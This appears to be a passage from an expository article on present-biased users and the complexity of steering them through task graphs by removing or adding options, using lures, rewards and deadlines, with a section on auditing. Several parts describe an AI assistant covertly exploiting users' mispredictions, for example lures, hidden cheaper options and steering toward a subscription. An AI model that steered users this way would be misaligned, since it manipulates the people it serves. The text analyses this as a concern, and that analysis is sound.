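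- **Forgetting.** A user who intends to do a task at once but forgets it for a week has the same completion date as one who postpones it every day. Heidhues and Strack exclude forgetting by imagining a reminder at the start of each period. An assistant can send real reminders, but those may change the behaviour it is trying to measure.
- **Distraction.** A message that arrives just before the user starts work can delay the task without any change in how they weigh present and future costs. Interruptions tend to happen at the moment of action and not at the moment of planning, so they too can pass for bias.

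The assistant's own curation adds a further complication, because a user cannot reveal a preference for an option that the assistant has hidden.

### How much an error in β matters

Whether an error matters depends on which side of a threshold it falls. The bands of β in the earlier table of Alice's outcomes, for a reward of 24, come from three comparisons:

- She starts if 6 + 6β ≤ 24β, which means β is at least 1/3.
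- At a, she keeps to the cheapest route if 2 + 4β < 1 + 6β, which means β is above 1/2.
- At d, if she has left that route, she goes straight to the goal if 6 < 3 + 7β, which means β is above 3/7.

If an assistant estimates the user's β at 0.45 when it is really 0.40, it predicts a total cost of 13, but she will incur 17. If it estimates β at 0.55 when β is really 0.95, it still predicts her path correctly.

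All the pooled estimates are well above 1/2, so if Alice had average bias, she would take the route that takes the least effort, and the assistant could not save her any. Much of the waste in the theory's other examples also disappears at typical values of β. The table gives the β at which the wasteful behaviour stops, and shows whether that behaviour occurs at the average for everything other than money (0.75) and at the lower and higher estimates for effort (0.88 and 0.93).

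| Costly behaviour | Stops at β = | At 0.75 | At 0.88 | At 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the cheapest route | 1/2 | No | No | No |
| The student puts off homework that doubles daily | 1/2 | No | No | No |
| The user quits the two-step project halfway | 4/7 | No | No | No |
| The user postpones the 8-unit job at a cost of 3 each time | 5/8 | No | No | No |
| The user ends up with the late crunch on the tax return | 2/3 | No | No | No |
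| The worker puts off 7 hours of work and does 8 later | 7/8 | Yes | No | No |
| The reader works through 40 digests | 9/10 | Yes | Yes | No |

The theorems do not require β to be 1/2 or less. That assumption mainly keeps the examples short. A milder bias still produces large losses if delaying takes little enough effort or can go on for long enough. A user with β = 0.93 will postpone an 8-hour job whenever postponing takes less than about 34 minutes, and dismissing a reminder takes a few seconds. The same user will put off homework that grows by 7 percent a day, which roughly doubles in ten days and grows more than 800-fold in a hundred.

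The averages also hide users like those in the dramatic examples. For illustration, if β followed a bell curve across users with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one user in ten would have a β below 1/2 when the average is 0.75, and about one in forty when the average is 0.9.

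## Removing options so that the user finishes

If a user has to reach the goal, an assistant that can delete any number of options can force any route, however much effort it takes, by deleting every action that is not on it. But most users can give up. To get them to finish, the assistant has to leave options that look worthwhile to them at every step. This restricts what it can make them do, even with no limit on how many options it can delete.

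### Deadlines as removed options

Removing options never helps an unbiased user, who takes the easiest route anyway, but it can help a present-biased one. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* gives the example of a student who has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16 to her, but her β is 1/2, so she values the future reward at 8.

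She does no project in the first week and plans to do one in each of the other two. In the second week, she perceives the effort of keeping to that plan as 4 + ½ · 4 = 6 and the effort of leaving both projects to the end as 1 + ½ · 9 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the third week the work takes an effort of 9, which is more than 8, and she drops the course.

The instructor can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of the second week. This deadline removes from the task graph the state in which two weeks have passed and she has done nothing. She now does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes with a total effort of 9.

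The timing of a deadline matters too. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) describes a girl whose family offers her 1 euro to wash the car. The car gets dirtier, so washing it on day i takes effort equivalent to i/50 euros, while waiting takes none. With β = 1/3, she puts the job off every day until day 50, when even washing the car tomorrow no longer seems worth it. A deadline on any of the first 16 days gets the car washed, but one on day 17 fails because the effort, 17/50, is more than the 1/3 that the reward seems to be worth. She always waits until the last permitted day, so an early deadline also saves her effort. The job takes 0.02 euros' worth on day 1 and 0.32 on day 16.

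Offering more money is a poor substitute for removing options. If the user has 100 days, she will wait until day 100 whatever the reward, and by then the family would have to offer 6 euros.

### How much work a single route can demand

Suppose the assistant has deleted everything except one route. The user carries out each step only if its cost plus β times the cost of the later steps is at most βr. Dividing by β gives

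(cost of this step) / β + (cost of all later steps) ≤ r.

At the first step, this means the whole route costs at most r, because dividing the first term by β never makes it smaller. A user who has only one route and is free to quit therefore never finishes at a loss.

A user who finishes can still lose almost all of the benefit. With β = 1/2, a reward of 12 looks like 6. The user will carry out steps that take 1.5, 3 and 6 units of effort, in that order, because the remaining effort looks like exactly 6 before each step. The total is 10.5, which leaves a gain of 1.5, even if the assistant has hidden a route that would have taken 1. Adding smaller steps at the beginning can bring the total as close to 12 as the assistant likes, if the network contains such a route. A milder bias doesn't prevent this. With β = 0.9, two steps of 1.08 and 10.8 add up to 11.88.

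A computer can quickly find the easiest single route that the user will finish. Fomin and Strømme published the method in 2019, in a paper also called *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. It works backwards from the goal, checking each arrow once. At each point, it keeps only actions that pass the test above, with the best route found so far as the "later steps". Sometimes it finds no route, even though the user would finish if the assistant left more options in place.

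### When one good route is not enough

Suppose a user wants a safety certificate that is worth 12 hours of effort to them, and β is again 1/2. The task graph has four actions:

- s–v: 2 hours of registration and reading.
- v–t: one session of 8 hours, which completes the certificate.
- v–w: a first session of 3 hours.
- w–t: a second session of 6 hours, which completes the certificate.

The perceived reward is 6 throughout. The assistant can show either way of finishing, or both.

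| Options shown | Perceived cost at s | Perceived cost at v | Perceived cost at w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session only | 2 + ½ · 8 = 6 | 8 | – | Quits at v |
| Two sessions only | 2 + ½ · 9 = 6.5 | – | – | Never begins |
| Both | 6, planning one session | 8 for one session, 3 + ½ · 6 = 6 for two | 6 | Finishes in 11 hours |

With both options on the list, the user begins because of the single session, then finds it too long and takes the two shorter ones. The single session is a lure, an option that attracts the user but they never take. The route a user ends up following may not work on its own, which Kleinberg and Oren found somewhat surprising. Here, the user would not begin if only the two shorter sessions were listed, because they decide whether to begin by looking at the route they plan to follow, and the route with the single session is an hour shorter.

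A lure has to take little effort in total but begin with a demanding step. The single session works as a lure only if it takes between 6 and 8 hours, because the user would never register if it were longer and would take the session if it were shorter.

Lures can arise without anyone designing them. Fomin and Strømme describe Bob, who has β = 1/3 and is considering a five-day course worth 59 to him. Working evenly would cost 6 on the first day and 10 on each of the others, or 46 in all. A second plan has daily costs of 6, 6, 10, 16 and 10, or 48 in all. A third postpones more of the work and leaves a cost of 21 for the last day, when Bob values the reward at only 19⅔. Left alone, Bob starts with the even plan, switches to the second, then to the third, and drops out on the last day.

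Removing only the third plan makes the user finish, and no other removal does. He still starts because of the even plan and switches to the second, but now he completes it. If the even plan were also removed, the perceived cost at the start would be 6 + ⅓ · 42 = 20 and he would not enrol. If the second plan were removed, he would quit on the second day.

Kleinberg and Oren proved that, however large the network, a motivating subgraph from which nothing more can be removed has at most two options at any point: the action the user takes and one lure. If a point had two lures, only the easier one would figure in the user's plans, so the assistant could delete the other without changing what the user does.

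### Lures and honesty

The assistant need not say anything false about the certificate, since the single session exists, takes 8 hours, and is open to the user. The user mispredicts their own future behaviour, and an assistant that has run the calculation knows this.

In this case the mistake helps the user, who spends 11 hours on something worth 12. They would have gained nothing if the list had offered only the two sessions, and lost 2 hours if it had offered only the single one.

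The same device can also cause a loss. If three sessions of 1.5, 3 and 6 hours replace the two, the user still registers because of the 8-hour session and still switches at v, but spends 12.5 hours on a certificate worth 12. Without the lure, the user would have perceived a cost of 2 + ½ · 10.5 = 7.25 at the start and stayed away. A user who is free to quit never finishes at a loss when there is only one route, but can do so when the list includes a lure.

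Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz model a similar arrangement between employers and workers in *Long-term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*. In their model, an employer offers naive workers a "virtual" contract that they plan to choose later and a "real" one that they end up choosing. The virtual contract motivates the workers and lets the employer leave them worse off than if they had turned the job down.

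Kleinberg and Oren defend their example of the violinist who never becomes a concert performer by suggesting that the deception in such cases may not be any one party's responsibility. That defence is weaker for an assistant that worked out what the user would do before choosing the list. The user may already have held the mistaken belief, but the assistant selected the options to exploit it.

One way to judge a list is to ask whether it would still work if the assistant explained it. A deadline would, because a student who knows why the instructor set it still has to meet it. A lure may stop working once it is explained. If the assistant says "you will probably switch to the two sessions and spend 11 hours" and the user believes this, the perceived effort at the start becomes 6.5 and they don't register. If the user doesn't believe it, the lure still works. A sophisticated user would make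 the forecast without help, so a lure has no effect on them and a single path is enough.

So candour can leave the user worse off, in this example by one hour. The assistant can avoid the conflict if it can make the certificate slightly more valuable to the user, perhaps by pointing out a use the user had overlooked. If the certificate is worth 13 hours instead of 12, the user will complete the two sessions without a lure.

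### Why it is hard to choose the list

Kleinberg and Oren asked in 2014 whether a fast method could find a motivating subgraph. Tang and colleagues, and independently Albers and Kraft, proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard but that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, in this case by simulating the user.

Both proofs rely on the narrow range in which a lure works. They use networks with one main route and many side options. The user must stay on the main route to finish, and needs a lure at one point after another to keep going.

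Tang and colleagues encode a standard logic puzzle in such a network. The puzzle has a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means determining whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Each condition becomes a point on the main route that needs a lure. Every possible lure has two parts, each either easy or hard, and it works only if one part is easy and the other hard. If both are easy, the user leaves the main route and later gives up. If both are hard, the user gives up before getting that far.

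Each letter has its own second part of the lure, shared by all conditions that mention the letter. Deleting the low-effort version of this part sets the letter to false, and deleting the high-effort version sets it to true. A list of options that gets the user to the goal is therefore also a solution to the puzzle.

Albers and Kraft start from a different hard problem: deciding whether several given pairs of points in a network can be connected by routes that share no points. They run the lures through that network and add charges where each lure enters and leaves it. The charges add up to the right amount only if every lure leaves by its own exit, which is possible only if such routes exist.

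Both proofs need many lures, but Fomin and Strømme proved that the problem remains NP-complete even if the assistant looks only for lists with a single branching point, meaning one point at which the user has a choice. Their proof uses the problem of picking numbers that add up exactly to a target, such as picking 3 and 7 from 3, 6 and 7 to reach 10. The single lure is a chain of stages, one for each number. At each stage the assistant either leaves the effort in or lets the user pass without any. The lure works only within a range so narrow that the chosen numbers must add up exactly to the target.

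This proof relies on costs whose number of digits grows with the list, and nobody knows a user's effort that exactly. For whole-number costs that add up to W, and at most b branching points, Fomin and Strømme give a method whose running time grows like the product n · W raised to a power proportional to b, where n is the number of points. This is manageable when costs are measured in hours, at least for one or two branching points. They also show that the power probably has to grow with b, because the problem is W[1]-hard for the number of branching points even when the costs are small.

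The difficulty in the proofs comes from long series of lures and very finely graded costs, neither of which is found in a tax return or a week-long course.

An assistant may also care which route the user takes. Oren and Soker (2019), in *Principal-Agent Problems with Present-Biased Agents*, assign every action a value to the principal, here the assistant. The principal collects the values along the user's path only if the user reaches the goal, and it wants the list of options that yields the highest total.

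If the user could not quit, the principal would find the most valuable route and remove every other option. When the user can quit, even deciding whether a given route can be forced is NP-complete, and it remains so when actions have only two possible costs. The user may abandon the route if it is the only one left, so the principal has to find other options that encourage the user to continue without leading them off the route.

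The problem becomes tractable when each action has one of two costs and the lures consist of a fixed number of paths, p. A path's total cost then depends only on how many low-cost and high-cost actions it contains, so Oren and Soker's method can track these counts instead of every possible path. Its running time is proportional to p · n^(4p). For a network of 100 points, that is about 100 million steps for one path and 3 · 10²⁴ for three.

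### The smallest reward that is enough

An assistant that cannot find the ideal list might instead settle for one that needs a slightly larger reward. Albers and Kraft look for the smallest reward at which some motivating subgraph exists, and show that leaving only one route requires a reward within a guaranteed factor of that minimum. They give two ways to choose the route.

One approach is to leave the user only the cheapest route. If that route costs D, a reward of D/β is always enough, because the user perceives the reward as D and the perceived cost never exceeds D. No list of options can work with a reward below D, because even the cheapest route has a perceived cost of at least βD at the start. So this approach needs at most 1/β times the smallest reward that works with any list.

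The other way is to keep only the route whose largest single step is as small as possible. Call the size of that step c. Every route contains a step of at least c, so every list needs a reward of at least c/β. On the chosen route, the user always faces a step of at most c now and fewer than n later steps of at most c each, so a reward of c/β + n · c is enough. This is at most 1 + βn times the smallest reward that would be enough with any list.

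Keeping only the route with the least total effort works well when β is large, while keeping only the route whose largest step is smallest works well when β is small. Switching between them at β = 1/√n guarantees that the required reward is within a factor of 1 + √n of the minimum for every β. In the certificate example, the first route requires a reward of 16 and the second requires 13, but keeping both requires only 12.

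No fast method can do much better in the worst case. Albers and Kraft proved that no fast method can guarantee a factor of √n/4 unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-hard problems have fast solutions. When they cite this result in a 2017 paper, they give the factor as √n/3.

The proof amplifies a small failure by putting a long chain of steps, with an exit at each one, in front of the network that may contain the separate routes. If the separate routes exist, a modest reward gets the user through the whole chain. If they don't, the lures are slightly off, and the user takes one of the exits and reaches a final step that even a reward ρ times as large would not justify. Deleting all the exits does not help, because the chain then looks ρ times too long from the start. So a method that always came within a factor of ρ could be used to tell whether the separate routes exist. The square root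 in the result comes from the chain's length, which is 9ρ² steps.

These networks require a very strong bias. For a factor of 10, Albers and Kraft set β to 1/33. They could not have used a β much above 1/10, because leaving only the easiest route already keeps the factor to at most 1/β. At the pooled estimate of 0.88 for effort, that limit is 1.14, however large the network. Even the best arrangement of lures can reduce the reward that such a user needs by at most 12 percent compared with showing only the easiest route. An honest assistant therefore gives up little by not using lures with an average user.

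### Rewards along the way

The assistant can attach rewards to particular steps instead of removing options. Take the user who puts off a job that requires 8 units of effort and is worth 20, where each delay requires another 3 units. With β = 1/2, postponing looks only 1 unit easier than finishing now, so a bonus of slightly more than 2 for finishing at the first opportunity is enough to make the user finish then.

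Removing the option to postpone would do the same without a bonus. But if β is 0.3, the user never starts even with that option removed, because they weigh 8 against a perceived reward of 6. A bonus still works, but it now has to be above 8.7.

A reward can also lure someone into doing unpaid work. In an example from Albers and Kraft, the girl's family offers her 10 euros if she washes the car and then cleans her room. To her, the effort of washing the car is now equivalent to losing 1 euro, and the effort of cleaning the room to losing 6. With β = 1/3, the whole deal looks like a gain of a third of a euro, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then requires the full 6 euros' worth of effort for a reward that looks like 3⅓, so she stops. The family, which wanted only the car washed, pays nothing, whereas an honest offer for the car alone would have cost 3 euros.

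Tang and colleagues studied the smallest total reward that gets the user to the goal under three sets of rules. The designer may place rewards that the user never collects, may place only rewards that the user does collect, or may also use negative rewards, whose absolute values count towards the total. Finding the smallest total is NP-hard in all three cases for every β below 1. Banning uncollected rewards would stop the designer from luring the user with rewards they never collect, but it would not make the best scheme easier to compute.

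Albers and Kraft count only what the designer pays out, and find that deciding whether the designer can get the user to finish without paying anything is NP-complete. This also rules out a fast approximation within any fixed factor, unless P = NP. Such an approximation would have to return zero whenever the true minimum is zero, so it would settle the question.

In their 2017 paper, Albers and Kraft replaced prohibition with penalty fees, which let the designer discourage an action without removing it. Kleinberg and Oren had already pointed out that a large enough penalty has the same effect as deleting the action. An assistant can similarly steer the user without omitting any options, by putting an option behind an extra form or a confirmation screen.

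## Limiting how many options may be removed

An assistant that wants to steer a user unnoticed can remove only a few options. In the T-path-deletion problem, Belova and colleagues study whether removing at most k options can get the user to the goal through every task in a prescribed set T.

### What one removal can do

The example is again Alice, the PhD student with β = 1/3 and a reward of 24. Her adviser, Bob, is most interested in the project d–t. Left alone, Alice follows s–a–d–e–t at a total cost of 17 and never does that project.

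If Bob leaves her only the route s–a–d–t, she never begins, because at the start she perceives its cost as 6 + ⅓ · (1 + 6) = 8⅓ and the reward as 8.

Removing only the option d–e is enough to get Alice to finish. The route through b and c is still available, so the degree seems to cost exactly 8 and she starts. At a she switches to d, as she did before. The only way forward from d is d–t, which costs 6, so she does the project and finishes. Her total cost falls from 17 to 13. She never completes the route through b and c, but she would not have started without it.

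With eight options, it is easy to work out what every single removal does.

| What Bob removes | What Alice does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | s–a–d–e–t | 17 |
| s–a, a–b, b–c or c–t | Never begins | 0 |
| d–e or e–t | s–a–d–t | 13 |
| a–d or d–t | s–a–b–c–t | 12 |

Bob can get Alice to take any of the network's three routes, or not to start at all, with at most one removal, so allowing him more would give him no further power. Alice starts only if the route through b and c is intact. Once she has started, what she chooses never appears to cost more than 8, so she never quits halfway.

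By the β = 1 standard, Bob's removal leaves Alice 4 units better off than no removal, but 1 unit worse off than if he had removed a–d. If a user had the average β for effort, 0.88, Bob would only harm her by pursuing his aim. She would take the route requiring the least effort unaided, and Bob could still get d–t done by removing a–b, which would raise her total effort from 12 to 13.

One removal can also do far more damage than this. Suppose the student with β = 0.4, whose homework starts at 1 unit of effort and doubles every day for ten days, has to hand it in eventually. A template available only today would cut the work to 0.7 units. Tomorrow's 2 units feel like 0.8 today, so the student uses the template. If the assistant leaves the template off the list, the student compares 1 unit today with 0.8 and waits. The student makes the same mistake every day and finally does 1,024 units of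 work.

### Trying every set

In a small network, trying every set of at most k removals is quick. With 30 options and k = 3, the number of sets is

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526.

The four terms count the ways to remove none, one, two and three options, and a computer can simulate the user's response to every one of these removals in a fraction of a second. If it tries the smallest removals first, it also finds the fewest options the assistant must remove. If it records every result, it produces a complete list of what the assistant could make this user do, like the table for Alice.

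With 1,000 options, there are about 167 million sets to check for k = 3, which is still feasible, but more than 10¹⁵ for k = 6.

### Why the budget makes the problem hard

Belova and colleagues proved that T-path-deletion is W[1]-hard for the budget k, even if the assistant prescribes only one task. A small budget alone is therefore very unlikely to make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

They start from the older problem of deciding whether deleting at most k links from a network whose links have lengths can make the shortest route from start to goal at least ℓ long. Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018), in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges*, explain that the problem arises in studies of how robust supply and communication networks are. They also report that Golovach and Thilikos had shown it to be W[1]-hard with respect to k.

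Belova and colleagues turn any instance of this shortest-route problem into a steering problem:

1. Double every length in the old network and treat the results as costs.
2. Add a new start and a new goal. The user can step from the new start into the old network, and from the old network to the new goal, at no cost.
3. Add a separate way to the goal, consisting of a free step followed by a step that costs 2ℓ − 1. The free step is the prescribed task.
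4. Make k + 1 copies of the free steps into and out of the old network, so that k removals cannot close it off.
5. Set the reward at 2ℓ/β, so that the user perceives it as 2ℓ and does not quit on the prescribed route.

The user's first step is free either way, so everything that costs anything lies in the future and β multiplies all of it. If the shortest route through the old network has length L, going that way seems to cost β · 2L, and the prescribed way seems to cost β · (2ℓ − 1). The user therefore carries out the prescribed task exactly when 2L is more than 2ℓ − 1. Because L and ℓ are whole numbers, that means L is at least ℓ. (Doubling the lengths rules out ties, since one side is always even and the other odd.)

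For example, let ℓ be 5 and let the old network have routes of length 3, 4 and 6. After doubling, these cost 6, 8 and 12, while the prescribed way costs 9. The assistant has to break the routes that cost 6 and 8. If they share an option, one removal is enough; otherwise it takes two. This is easy to work out for three routes, but a large network may have millions of overlapping short routes, and the assistant has to find a few options whose removal breaks them all.

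The difficulty here comes entirely from having to block many good alternatives with few removals. Without a limit on removals, the assistant would delete every copy of the free step into the old network. The argument does not depend on present bias, since the theorem holds for every β up to and including 1, and an unbiased user would make the same choice at the new start. It also does not depend on the finely balanced lures that made unlimited removal hard.

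### Small numbers do not make it easy

One might hope that the problem is hard only when costs are huge or projects very long. Belova and colleagues rule this out too. T-path-deletion remains NP-hard when any one of the following is true:

- No route that contains the prescribed tasks costs more than 6.
- The reward is at most 48.
- Only one route contains the prescribed tasks.
- Every option except one costs 1.
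- No route has more than eight steps.

The proof uses a variant of the network above with β at about 0.21, a much stronger bias than experiments usually find. But a milder bias would not make the problem easier. Bazgan and colleagues proved that the shortest-route problem is NP-hard for ℓ = 9 even when every link has length 1. Applying the five steps above to their networks gives a prescribed route that costs 17 and a reward of 18/β, which is a little over 20 for a user with β = 0.88.

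Their proof shows why the problem is hard even when all the numbers are small. Suppose a party host wants to leave out as few people as possible so that no two guests who have quarrelled both attend. The host's problem is NP-hard, even if the guests fall into three groups with no quarrels inside any group. Bazgan and colleagues give each guest one link in a network and turn each quarrel into a route of length 7 or 8 that uses both people's links. All other routes have a length of at least 9. Raising the shortest route to 9 therefore means deleting at least one person's link for every quarrel, so the smallest set of deletions is also the shortest list of people to leave out. A bigger party adds links to the network but does not make these routes longer.

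Their network has undirected links, whereas a task graph has arrows and no loops. Belova and colleagues state without a detailed proof that the hardness carries over. This is easy to confirm for this construction, because the links form layers and can all point from the start towards the goal.

Belova and colleagues conclude that the problem is W[1]-hard for k even when T is empty, meaning that the assistant only needs the user to finish, by any route. In the variant with β at about 0.21, a user who heads for the old network takes a first step that costs 1 and then faces one that costs 10. The perceived reward is also 10 and more work remains, so the user quits. The assistant can prevent this only by making the old network look unattractive from the start, which requires the same deletions as before.

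The problem is no easier if the assistant merely wants to save the user effort. Ignatiev's 2024 master's thesis, *Inconsistent Planning: Task Graph Modification*, examines this aim for a user who cannot quit. If the assistant removes nothing, the user's total effort is at most (1/β)ⁿ times the lowest total that any removals could achieve, where n is the number of points in the network. Ignatiev proves that no fixed-parameter method for the budget k can guarantee a factor of (1/β − ε)ⁿ for any positive ε, unless W[1]-hard problems have fixed-parameter methods. The proof places a trap like the doubling homework on the way into the earlier network. The user either stays out and spends modest effort, or falls in and spends an exponentially large amount, so even a rough estimate of the lowest total would reveal whether k deletions are enough. In the worst case, therefore, a fast method can guarantee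 little more than removing nothing does. For β = 0.88 and ten points, removing nothing guarantees a factor of about 3.6.

### Short projects and small budgets

Belova and colleagues give a method that is fast when the budget k and the number of steps on the longest route, m, are both small. Limiting only one of them does not make the problem tractable.

It relies on the fact that removing an option never makes another option look better, because the remaining routes stay the same. The assistant can therefore change the user's behaviour only by removing at least one option that the user takes or plans to take.

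The method uses this to narrow the search:

1. Simulate the user. If they carry out the prescribed tasks and finish, stop.
2. Otherwise, list every option that the user took or planned to take at any point.
3. Remove one option from that list, reduce the budget by one, and return to step 1. If this leads nowhere, try the next option on the list.

A plan made at the start has at most m steps, a plan made one step later at most m − 1, and so on. For m = 8, the list in step 2 contains at most 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 options. With a budget of three, the computer runs at most 1 + 36 + 36² + 36³ = 47,989 simulations. Trying every set of up to three options in a network of 1,000 would take 167 million simulations. The method saves nothing in Alice's case, because her successive plans include all eight of her options.

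The shortest-route problem behaves similarly. According to *A survey of parameterized algorithms and the complexity of edge modification* (2020), Golovach and Thilikos showed that it is fixed-parameter tractable for k and ℓ together.

Ignatiev notes that the same search can find k removals that reduce the user's effort. But if a user won't begin when every option is visible, there are no plans to disrupt, so no removal will get them to begin and the assistant has to add something instead.

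How often m is small is a matter of judgement. Belova and colleagues (2026) argue that m is bounded in most practical systems because limited attention and fatigue keep people from taking hundreds of successive steps to reach a goal. This seems right for a tax return or a course, but it is less convincing for a job that the user can put off every morning, since a year of daily delays is a route with 365 steps.

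### Projects with few real choices

Belova and colleagues found a second tractable case, in which projects can be long but routes must seldom diverge. Two routes in a task graph that split and meet again form a cycle, if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The number of independent cycles in a connected graph is the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus one. Alice's graph has 8 arrows and 7 points, so it has 8 − 7 + 1 = 2 independent cycles.

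A user can change their mind only at a point that lies on such a cycle. If a project has few such cycles, most of its steps are forced, and a computer can shrink the network without changing the answer. It first deletes points that are not on any route from the start to the goal. Then it merges forced steps. If x leads only to y, and y can be reached only from x and leads only to z, it replaces the two steps with a single step from x to z that takes as much effort as both together.

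The merging needs a correction, because a present-biased user finds one long step more off-putting than two short ones. On Alice's route through b and c, the steps b–c and c–t cost 2 each. At b she perceives them as 2 + ⅓ · 2 = 2⅔, whereas a merged step would look like a full 4. The method makes up for this by raising the reward at b from 24 to 28, which she perceives as 9⅓ instead of 8. She has 5⅓ to spare before quitting in either case. The general formula is

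new r(x) = the smaller of r(x) + ((1 − β)/β) · w(yz) and r(y) + w(xy)/β.

The first expression cancels the extra discouragement at x. The second keeps the user's decision at y about whether to quit the same as it would have been. Rewards that vary from point to point are only a calculation tool here, although Belova and colleagues call the version of the problem that allows them "false promises".

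Once nothing is left to merge, a network with f independent cycles has at most 8f + 3 points and 9f + 2 arrows, however many steps the project originally had. For f = 2, that is at most 19 points and 20 arrows, and 20 arrows have about a million subsets, few enough for a computer to try them all. Belova and colleagues also replace long cost values with shorter numbers that leave all the user's comparisons unchanged. The result is a polynomial kernel, a small equivalent problem whose size depends only on f.

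The limit rises quickly with f. Ten cycles allow 92 arrows, which is far too many to try every subset, but only about 130,000 subsets contain three arrows or fewer.

A small budget is not enough to allow this kind of compression, at least in the shortest-route problem. *Fractals for Kernelization Lower Bounds* (2015) shows that, under a standard assumption, fast preprocessing cannot always shrink an instance to a size polynomial in k and ℓ, even when the network is directed and has no loops.

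The guarantees from both methods weaken as the user gets more chances to postpone a job. Each extra chance lengthens the longest route by one step and adds a cycle, because the user can either finish now or wait and finish later. The fans that produce the greatest waste therefore get the weakest guarantees. This need not matter for a single simple job, where removing the first chance to postpone is enough.

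### What an auditor would have to check

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that an assistant with a budget of k removals cannot lead a certain user to a bad outcome, such as buying a subscription on the way to cancelling an account. The auditor must show that no set of at most k removals leads the user through the subscription. The assistant's problem is to decide whether such a set exists, so the theorems in these papers have a direct consequence for auditing, although the papers do not discuss it.

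A fast method that always gave the auditor the right answer would therefore also solve T-path-deletion, so certification is hard in general for the same reason that steering is.

The auditor's task is harder than the assistant's, however. An assistant needs only one set that works, and it may find one by trial and error or by imitating what worked on similar users. Anyone can then run a single simulation to confirm that the set works. An auditor who searches the same way and finds no harmful set cannot conclude that none exists, because one may be among the sets left untried.

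In the tractable cases, the auditor can also prove that no removal within the budget ends badly. With 30 options and a budget of three, the auditor runs the same 4,526 simulations, and if none ends badly, that is a proof. The search based on the user's plans also gives a proof if it finishes without finding a bad outcome, since it skips only removals that cannot affect the result. So does exhaustive search on a network with few cycles after merging.

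For larger networks, an auditor can use quick tests that rule out some outcomes but can't show that the others are possible. Removing options never makes an action seem to take less effort, so if an action already seems to take too much effort for the reward when every option is visible, no removal will get the user to take it. The auditor can also quickly set an upper limit on total effort. Alice quits rather than take a step that requires more than 8 units of effort, and her longest route has four steps, so no set of removals can bring her total above 32. This limit is valid, though well above the true maximum of 17.

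A more useful test counts separate alternatives. At the point where the user could take the bad action, the auditor finds a route that looks better to the user, sets its options aside, and searches the remaining options for another. If the auditor finds k + 1 such routes, k removals cannot break all of them, so the user will not take the bad action there. For example, if someone has four ways to close an account that share no options, and each looks easier than the one with the subscription, no three removals can steer them to the subscription.

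If the auditor runs out of routes sooner, the test is inconclusive. The number of removals needed may be larger than the number of separate routes, and it can be hard even to approximate. Bazgan and colleagues consider a version of the shortest-route problem in which deleting some links carries more weight than deleting others. They cite a proof that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 1.1377 of the lowest total weight in that version.

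## Adding options as well as removing them

If a user won't begin a project when every option is visible, removing options won't get them to start, but adding one might. In the simplest case, the user takes the added option. For example, the user abandoned the two-step project halfway at β = 1/2 because the second step took 4 units of effort and the reward seemed worth only 3.5. If the assistant offers a way to do the second step in two halves of 2, the perceived effort falls to 2 + ½ · 2 = 3, and the user finishes.

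Adding an option never raises the lowest perceived cost at the user's current point, so it never makes them quit there. But it may draw them onto a route that they abandon later.

Belova and colleagues call the general problem T-path addition. The assistant has a list A of extra options, each with a cost, and may add at most k of them so that the user completes every prescribed task on the way to the goal.

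### Shortcuts that the user must not take

Their 2024 results on adding options concern a special case. The assistant has already decided on the whole sequence of tasks, so the network starts as a single line with no alternatives. The user finds the line too long and doesn't start. The assistant may add shortcuts from one point on the line to a later one. A shortcut makes the project look shorter, but the user is supposed to do every task on the line, so the assistant fails if the user takes a shortcut.

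The certificate example fits this description. The single long session is a shortcut that replaces the two shorter ones, and offering it gets the user to register, even though they never take it.

Choosing a single shortcut is easy, but when the list is long, the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of additions k, even though the network is only a line. The proof uses a variant of the earlier puzzle about numbers that must add up exactly to a target. In this variant, one number is taken from each of several groups. For example, with the groups {5, 6, 8} and {5, 7, 9} and a target of 12, the only answer is 5 from the first group and 7 from the second.

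Each group becomes a stage on the line, and each number in it becomes the effort required for a possible shortcut past that stage. Two further shortcuts near the start make the user sensitive to the total. If the chosen numbers add up to 13 or more, the project looks too long to begin. If they add up to 11 or less, the user begins but soon leaves the line and skips a prescribed task. Only a total of exactly 12 avoids both problems. With ten groups of 100 numbers each, there are 10²⁰ possible selections.

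This proof assumes an extremely biased user. Each stage starts with a step that takes no effort and leaves all the effort for the second step, and the user has to be tempted by this every time. That requires β to be below 1/(2k) for k stages, or 1/4 for two stages and 1/20 for ten. The theorem therefore doesn't show that choosing shortcuts is hard when the user has an ordinary bias.

Belova and colleagues also found a case that a computer can solve quickly. Suppose the possible shortcuts form clusters, and between one cluster and the next there is a point on the line that no shortcut jumps over. Every route then goes through that point. The shortcuts the assistant adds beyond it affect earlier decisions only through D, the remaining distance from that point to the goal. All routes from earlier points include the same D, so D doesn't change which of them looks best. It affects only whether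 the user quits, and the user makes that decision as if the reward were r − D.

The computer can therefore start with the last cluster and work backwards. In each cluster, it finds the smallest D that still keeps the user on the line for each possible number of additions. The running time is 2^τ · nᶜ, where τ is the number of shortcuts in the largest cluster, n is the number of points and c is a constant. Thirty shortcuts have about a billion subsets, but if they fall into six clusters of five, the computer only has to check 6 · 32 = 192 subsets, each for a few values of D.

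### Switching the user to another plan

In their 2026 paper, which counts removals and additions together, Belova and colleagues call the problem T-path editing. Their example is an engineer who has to build and deploy a document-analysis system. His β is 1/2 and the reward is 36, so he carries on as long as the perceived cost is at most 18. He has four routes:

- s–b–f–t, which adapts the system by prompts alone, with costs 10, 2 and 10. Total 22.
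- s–a–d–t, with default settings and partial testing, with costs 10, 8 and 8. Total 26.
- s–b–e–t, a thorough route, with costs 10, 10 and 10. Total 30.
- s–c–f–t, another thorough route, also with costs 10, 10 and 10. Total 30.

His team lead wants him to do the evaluation step b–e. She can remove any option and add a link from a to b that costs 1.

| Edits | What the engineer does | Total cost |
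|---|---|---|
| None | s–b–f–t | 22 |
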